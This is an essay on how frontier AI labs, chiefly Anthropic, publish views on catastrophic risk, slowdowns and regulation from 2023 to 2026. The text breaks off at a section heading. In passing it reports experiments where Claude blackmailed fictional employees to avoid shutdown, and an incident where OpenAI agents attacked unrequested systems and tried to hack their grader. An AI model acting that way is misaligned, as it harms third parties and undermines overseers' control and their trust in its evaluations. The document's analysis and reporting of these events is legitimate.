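# Whether and how AI labs that warn of AI's dangers should publish their views on risk and governance

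## What do AI labs publish about risk and governance?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their technology and the rules they want governments to make for it, in texts ranging from a comment on a web forum to a report of almost two hundred pages. Some of these texts contain promises, but many do not. Readers who cannot tell which ones do may trust a company too much, or accuse it of breaking a promise it never made.

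*Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word "lab" makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups of researchers. The objection has some merit. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. But the term is still common, and it does little harm if readers understand that these labs are companies.

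Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, describes alignment as "making sure that an A.I. system does what humans want it to do". More exactly, an aligned system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment gets harder as systems become more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's.

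Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Companies define these terms differently. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic uses catastrophic risk to cover "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and declines to adopt any statutory definition. The policy's threshold on new biological and chemical weapons uses an event at least as bad as COVID-19 as its benchmark.

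### Why a lab that warns owes an explanation

An Anthropic-style lab is a frontier lab that tells the public its own technology could cause a catastrophe and gives reasons for building it anyway. Outsiders need to see that reasoning because it is the lab's justification for going ahead, and a catastrophe would reach many people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. By contrast, a toaster maker believes its toasters are safe enough to sell, even though one could start a fire. A court or a standards office can check that belief, and much of the risk falls on the buyer.

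In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "peculiar" and its decision to develop powerful AI "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, careful companies should be among those leading the development. The bet could fail if, for example, rivals would have moved more slowly without competition from Anthropic, or if Anthropic turns out to be no more careful than they are.

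In *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023), Peter Barnett argues that labs should give more than a general justification for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its charter, OpenAI uses the term for systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, 2025). Barnett lists reasons that might make building it defensible: fear of a less careful lab, fear of a world with several rival AGIs, fear of China, and the need to study large models in order to align larger ones. Barnett says a lab should state which of these it relies on and which "specific, verifiable observations" would lead it to consider stopping.

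In its 2023 statement, Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if safety proved unachievable. But it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and it listed no observations that would show that this had happened. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, notes that the statement does not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, and that a claim that they will resist "needs extended justification". Calls for Anthropic to give its reasons have increased as the company has grown. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking, an effort led by their own organisation, appeared the day before the company's shares began trading and now has more than 1,000 signatories.

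### How the practice grew

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022. That December Rob Bensinger, writing on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised OpenAI for publishing a plan that both men thought mistaken, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. The argument was that writing a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. Anthropic published its core views in March 2023. DeepMind's alignment team and OpenAI also published accounts of their strategies that year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable systems. In September 2023 Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts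 that the third version, released in February 2026, dropped a commitment to pause and added regular risk reports. The first legal duties to publish, including those in California's SB 53, also came in 2026.

### The kinds of document

A position statement sets out what a lab believes about AI risk or what it thinks governments should do. Anthropic's core views of 8 March 2023 are a typical example, written as "we" throughout. An essay by a chief executive is similar but appears under one person's name, and it can announce decisions as well as opinions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay to announce a six-week delay of the company's next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress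 by January", and that he urged the federal government to act on pauses in AI training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same decision as a pause. The difference matters to anyone who later wants to check whether Anthropic did what it announced, because a six-week delay has an end date.

An alignment plan is more technical. OpenAI's, from August 2022, has three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone, and then train models to do alignment research. The plan is useful to critics because it lists its own weak points. OpenAI conceded, for instance, that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the third part would fail.

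In safety frameworks, labs tell staff and outsiders which tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. The central table of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matches protections to levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and in December Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as "a voluntary framework".

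Risk reports apply such a framework to actual models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its second, appeared in August. It breaks its argument into numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so a reader can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole argument. The report is 186 pages long, and its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission, made about an unreleased model, that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

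Outsiders have begun to review these reports in a way they could not review a position statement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and to other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

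AI labs publish policy proposals for governments. Anthropic's *Policy* page presents an Advanced AI Framework that would require developers of the most capable models to test for the most serious risks, engage independent evaluators and disclose incidents. Anthropic plans to publish another proposal, on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

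AI labs also publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is written primarily for the model itself, and the company uses it in training. Its blunt passage about a calculated bet appears in the opening overview, before the detailed guidance on helpfulness and ethics. The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and the company warns in the preface that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

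Finally, employees make personal statements, which don't bind their labs but sometimes contain what the official text leaves out. Jan Leike, one of three people who signed OpenAI's 2022 plan, replied under Bensinger's post and pointed readers to a longer defence of the approach. Anthropic's core views describe optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios without giving their probabilities. When asked about this on a forum, an Anthropic researcher declined to give an "official organizational probability distribution", but said that colleagues' views averaged out to a roughly even spread. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance that safety is essentially unsolvable, a figure the researcher called "absolutely terrifying".

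### Belief, forecast, plan, commitment, demand

Knowing the kind of document does not settle how to read a given sentence in it, because most of these texts mix five things.

A belief is a claim about how the world is, such as "catastrophe is possible." Evidence can make that claim more or less credible, but almost nothing short of a proof of safety could refute it. A company can state a belief that it does not hold. Outsiders would learn this only from its private papers or from conduct that would make no sense if the company were sincere.

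A forecast can be proved wrong once its date passes, but labs often give probabilities, which a single outcome can rarely confirm or refute. In 2023, for example, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. That estimate may still have been reasonable even if no such systems exist by 2033. To tell whether the company forecasts well, readers would need to score many such forecasts together.

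Forecasts can also have practical consequences. Under the RSP, one threshold counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the company declared this threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. Disputing the declaration therefore means disputing a prediction. A day earlier, the company's published assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had placed that model below the threshold. Zinner accepts that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

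A plan is what the lab intends to do. The lab can drop it without breaking a promise, but outsiders can check whether the lab carried it out if it has a date and a measure of success. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and described its confidence as "moderate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, though it had specified the comparison in advance.

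A commitment is a statement about the lab's own future conduct that others can see it break. The first RSP required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website an October 2024 admission that one round finished three days late. The remedy, also described there, was to lengthen the interval to six months. This small lapse was visible only because the commitment specified how often to test. Some commitments are conditional. One set in the current RSP applies only where Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so a critic alleging a breach would first have to show that the condition held.

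A demand on government concerns what others should do. Anthropic's view that companies "should be required to publish" evaluations of catastrophic risk cannot be broken by Anthropic, whatever it publishes itself. <br>

What would discredit the demand is lobbying against a law that did what it asks.

Labs do not always keep these categories apart. Anthropic's RSP does so better than most. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". But a footnote to the table column for the company's plans calls the column's contents "commitments".

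### A passage from 2023, labelled

The core views open with a summary in three points. The second and third contain seven sentences, shortened here.

| Sentence | Label | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well" | Belief | A training method that works on powerful systems |
| Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems robustly helpful, honest and harmless | Belief | The same, from any developer |
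| Rapid progress will disrupt society and may set off races between companies or nations | Forecast | Rapid progress without disruption; the "may" is safe either way |
| The results could be catastrophic | Belief | Hardly anything short of a proof of safety |
| Anthropic is most optimistic about a varied approach led by experiment | Belief | Better results from other approaches |
| Anthropic is pursuing several lines of research to build reliably safe systems | Plan, already under way | Staff and money going elsewhere |
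| A key goal is to speed up safety work in particular | Plan | Safety work falling behind the rest |

The seven sentences include no commitment or demand. The demand is in the introduction, where Anthropic writes that safety research "should be supported by a wide range of public and private actors". Much later, Anthropic comes closest to a commitment when it writes that it plans in "the near future" to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards can be met, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Under the scheme above, this is a plan to make a commitment. Anthropic made the first of these commitments six months later, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). But the March 2023 statement included no threshold, standard or date, so nobody outside the company could have shown that Anthropic had broken it.

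## What has Anthropic said since 2023, and how do other labs compare?

Since 2023 Anthropic has repeatedly addressed three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether AI development should slow down, and what governments should do. It has mostly described the likelihood of catastrophe in words, with few numbers. Its answers to the other two questions changed a great deal in 2026. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a substantial slowdown as untenable, but by September he was calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic asked governments to do almost nothing in 2023, but has since called for them to have the power to block dangerous models.

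Four of the six main texts are essays on Amodei's own website. They are partly personal, but he uses "we" to mean Anthropic and announces company decisions in them, so it is fair to read them as the company's position too.

### 2023: three scenarios

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023), Anthropic said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It said the task could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and described three scenarios along that range.

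In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already close to good enough. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, another existing method, an AI provides much of the feedback by applying written principles. The main dangers would then be misuse, widespread automation and shifts of power between countries. Anthropic's work would matter less, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with those problems.

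In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the dangers and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety methods do not work and try to get the world's institutions to act. In a slightly less hopeless case, this could mean putting everyone's effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

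Anthropic warned that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well on every test may be safe or may only be good at passing tests. The company therefore said it should assume it might be in the worst scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

This is hard to reconcile with training ever larger models. Anthropic argued in its defence that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are dangerous, only work on large models can prove it. To limit the side effects, it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

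The text contains little about slowing down or about government. Anthropic wrote that it "might prefer" a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for. It asked policymakers, companies and civil society to put serious effort into research and planning, but proposed no law.

Andy Matuschak's complaint that Anthropic left out incentives applies directly to this plan. The company's actions depend on which scenario it believes it is in, and the people who decide this would lose a great deal of money by concluding the worst. Matuschak also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and why the public should not simply demand that Anthropic stop. His claim that the company ignored intentional misuse is slightly too strong, since Anthropic lists it among the dangers of the optimistic scenario, though the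 company says little more about it.

Some of these points appear in Anthropic's later texts. Amodei's January 2026 essay, for example, has a chapter on misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" among AI companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field.

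On incentives, Amodei points to Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic's past sacrifices are some evidence of how it will act, but it made them when it had less to lose. They don't provide the argument Matuschak wanted for why Anthropic would not eventually give in to the incentives.

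### January 2026: more dangers, but no slowdown

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. The essay is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought such a system might be only one or two years away. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considers the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

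The 2023 text had named two sources of risk: systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the disruption that rapid progress would cause. Amodei now discussed five. AI systems might turn against people of their own accord. Terrorists might use AI to kill on a large scale, most worryingly with biological weapons. A government or company might use it to seize power. AI might cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. Very fast scientific progress might have unforeseen harmful effects.

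On the first of these, Amodei rejects two opposite views. One is that AI systems will not do anything dangerous unprompted, because developers train them to follow instructions. In response, he cites Anthropic's experiments in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. The other is that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei objects that this is a loose argument about incentives rather than a proof, and that it depends on a model pursuing one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

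He accepts a more moderate argument, that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that it will do more damage as models become more capable. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though not probable on theoretical grounds alone. He doesn't estimate that probability, and says only that "our odds are good" if people act carefully.

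Amodei has been more exact in conversation. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go very badly at 25 percent. Many people treat this as his p(doom), or estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, although "very badly" could include less severe outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment work, put the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a post on a personal blog that is hostile to the company.

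Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected to how Amodei treats people who estimate the risk to be higher than he does. Amodei warns readers against "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Greenblatt agrees that some people argue for high risk sensationally and unreasonably. But he thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is much more likely than Amodei implies, and that Amodei makes this view look bad by linking it to its worst advocates. Greenblatt finds this especially dangerous in a text that seems partly meant to reassure the world that Anthropic is acting safely enough.

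Amodei's essay partly replies to this. He says that many people have thought about AI risk soberly for years, and he gives reasons for rejecting the pessimists' argument instead of only mocking it. Critics dispute those reasons too. Amodei calls the single-minded pursuit of a goal a hidden assumption, but a commenter under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is a conclusion that pessimists have argued for carefully.

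Greenblatt's objection still holds after the reply, because Amodei argues mostly against the claim that disaster is inevitable, and someone who puts the chance of takeover at 40 percent isn't claiming that. A 40 percent risk would also justify far more drastic policy measures than Amodei was proposing.

He called the idea of stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would get there almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. He thought "a slight moderation" was the most that was possible. Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

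He asked governments for those export controls and for transparency laws, which require AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He cited California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had supported. He wrote that stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence, because badly designed tests would waste time and provoke a backlash.

### June 2026: an option to pause and a power to block

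By the spring, Anthropic was talking more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, with less and less human work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Clark heads the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society.

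The institute set out its evidence on 4 June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The evidence included a report that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. People's ability to monitor and control AI systems would then matter much more, because each system would shape the next. On its own, the amount of code is weak evidence that self-improvement might come that soon, since engineers can ship more code without making better discoveries.

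The passage on slowing down drew more attention. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The institute would help build the systems needed for a credible pause, including ways for developers to check that others around the world had really stopped. Sloan (2026) thought in *The architecture of a pause* that this might be Anthropic's clearest statement of the kind so far.

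Anthropic's June statement only partly departed from Amodei's position in January. He had said that a large slowdown could not happen, and the company now said that one would be good if it could. Anthropic still feared that a badly organised slowdown would only help the least careful developers catch up. It also saw little use in stopping alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes that passage at second hand. Anthropic's promise to work on verification was new, and Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible partly because verification was lacking.

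The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research to dispute that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, a pause would have serious downsides and prevent little. But Anthropic's case for having the option to pause depends only on a reasonable chance that AI research will outpace people's ability to check the results, which could happen without an all-powerful system.

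*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's second text that month, turns to government and argues that transparency is no longer enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed, in his view, that frontier models threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might come soon, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own shortly after.

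Amodei now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Developers of models above a certain amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outside body test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, but only over these four dangers and with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

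This change fits what Amodei wrote in January, that stronger evidence should lead to stronger rules. But he had not said what evidence would be enough, so readers could not predict when he would change his mind.

He also explained Anthropic's earlier requests differently. In January he had presented transparency laws as the right place to start. In June he wrote that those laws, export controls and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Anthropic had evidently based its requests on what it thought it could get as well as on what it thought was needed. So readers can't assume that a lab thinks its policy proposals would make its technology safe.

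### Autumn 2026: the call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for the ability to "pace" AI development. Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Amodei (2026) took up the term on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

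Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

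He also explained why he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act in the world, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is consistent with Anthropic's view in 2023 that the worst problems might appear only in more capable systems. It omits that a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write laws, though Amodei does mention public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now.

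The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support, because agreements between competitors can be illegal.
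- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still makes the geopolitical argument from January, saying the plan should preserve America's lead in AI, but how much of that lead he was willing to give up for caution had changed. Downes was not convinced that the steps would deal with the dangers Amodei described. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race. The second and third steps involve governments, but in September the only step under way was the one in which a lab chooses to let evaluators in.

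On 30 November Amodei published the second part, which outlined a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. He wrote that the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it. An Anthropic draft bill that Politico had published in October would have overridden some state laws. Amodei also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

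Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a model advancing the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on better models. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in the same essay, applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Amodei called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that period is hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

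Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Over six generations, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. The proposed law might therefore provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September, but Anthropic's voluntary version would fall far short.

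Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible, since one can want that option without wanting to use it now, but the emphasis is very different. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he did not say what would change his mind.

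Amodei had also become clearer about the likelihood of catastrophe. He said the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that with the right choices it can be very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Having a careful company in the lead helps if good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, but otherwise that company is mostly helping everyone reach the danger sooner.

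### What other labs say

OpenAI has described the danger much as Anthropic has, and for a time it was more specific about what governments should do. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman wrote that some people think the risks are fictitious, but that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He suggested that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. That May, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Anthropic's core views, published the same spring, did not include a proposal that specific.

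By November 2025 OpenAI had become more wary of regulation. In *AI progress and recommendations* it still described the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic", and said safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. But it wanted few new burdens on present-day AI and objected to a patchwork of 50 state laws. The next month, according to Coinlive, it said it was researching how to develop self-improving systems safely.

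On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI and Anthropic now both want a slower approach to superintelligence. OpenAI's proposal limits how capable AI may become at each stage, while Anthropic's waiting period limits how quickly each model can help to build the next.

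Google's AI developers speak of extreme risk more readily than the company does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In April 2025, DeepMind's researchers published a long technical paper on AGI safety that treats permanent harm to humanity as a possibility to plan for, without estimating its probability. A month earlier, Google had told the US government that "AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and asked for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. Someone who read only the researchers' paper would be misled about what Google wanted from lawmakers.

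Meta has said much less about catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) is mostly about giving people powerful AI to use for their own ends. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta was more concrete in its February 2025 safety framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. There it said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that Europe was going in the wrong direction.

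Elon Musk's record is the least consistent. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause for six months, then announced his own lab, xAI, less than four months later. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 percent and supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 covers both malicious use and loss of control. Musk and Hassabis both agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Trent, but their agreement doesn't commit them to a particular speed.

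The easiest way to compare the Chinese lab Zhipu AI with its Western rivals is to look at a text they signed together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu's signature shows that at least one Chinese developer was willing to accept publicly that a model might be too dangerous to build. But we can infer little from it about how likely Zhipu thinks that is, because each company chooses its own thresholds.

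| Lab | How likely is catastrophe? | Should development slow? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A real risk that the right choices can make very small (2026) | Yes, but without a pause (2026) | Require outside testing, block dangerous models, limit the use of new models to build better ones (2026) |
| OpenAI | "Potentially catastrophic" (2025) | Labs should agree on limits to capability (2026) | Few new burdens on present-day AI, no patchwork of state laws (2025) |
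| Google DeepMind | Severe harm is possible; no estimate (2025) | Hassabis agreed with Amodei's call (2026) | Google: federal rules that override state laws on frontier models (2025) |
| Meta | "Novel safety concerns" (2025) | Only for a model with a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce (2025) | Regulate less than the EU's code of practice does (2025) |
| xAI | Musk: 10 or 20 percent (2024) | Musk signed the pause letter (2023) and agreed with Amodei's call (2026) | Musk: pass California's bill on the largest models (2024) |
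| Zhipu AI | Severe risks are possible (2024) | Only for a model whose risks stay above the threshold (2024) | Advise companies on risk thresholds (2024) |

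## What is gained when a lab publishes its views?

Writing about catastrophic risks takes a lab's time and can help its rivals, so publishing needs some benefit to justify it. Defenders point to four benefits: outsiders can criticise the lab's assumptions, people who know less than the lab get a warning, competitors find out what they might agree on, and the lab attracts staff and supporters who care about safety. The evidence for these benefits is uneven. Publishing has helped most when the material was concrete enough for others to check or copy, such as a step-by-step plan or a chart of the lab's own progress.

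### Exposing assumptions to criticism

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote up Yudkowsky and Soares's challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind. He reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had any plan for alignment, even a secret or bad one. Soares guessed that individuals inside each company had plans, or pieces of plans, but that the company had never settled on one. Bensinger admitted that nobody had checked this with the companies, and said he hoped it was wrong.

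An example illustrates their case for a written plan. Suppose a lab intends to have AI systems do its alignment research. To write that plan down, the staff must say how capable the AI helper has to be, how they will know they can trust it, and what they will do if a rival gets there first. Different teams may have been assuming different answers for years. Once the answers are written down together, someone can notice that two of them conflict. When new evidence undermines one answer, the staff can also work out which other decisions depended on it. Bensinger hoped that labs would compete to have the most sensible plan. The plan he asked for could branch where the future was uncertain and leave sensitive details vague, but it had to be more than a promise to be "particularly conscientious about safety" once AGI existed.

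Anthropic published its core views three months later. By then people had been publicly asking the company which dangers worried it most, what evidence would move it away from its experimental approach, and whether it would stop competing and help another careful project that was close to AGI. The core views partly answer the first question but do not answer the last.

It is harder to show that criticism changed anyone's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares thought OpenAI was wrong to rely on relatively unaligned AI to align later AI, but in July 2023 OpenAI made an automated alignment researcher the goal of a new team. Still, OpenAI's published plan let people disagree about a particular step, which they could not do with Anthropic or DeepMind at the time.

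Official plans have another problem, which Bensinger himself raised while arguing about something else. Some commenters thought he should have shown the companies a draft. He replied that highly polished writing tends to hide people's real reasons behind more respectable ones, and that a text reviewed by many colleagues tends to express what the group can accept. Everyone in an organisation may believe something and still feel that the organisation shouldn't say it. A lab's position statement is both highly polished and heavily reviewed. By Bensinger's argument, outsiders should expect it to leave out some of the most important assumptions, and should also read what employees write in their own names.

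### Warning people who know less

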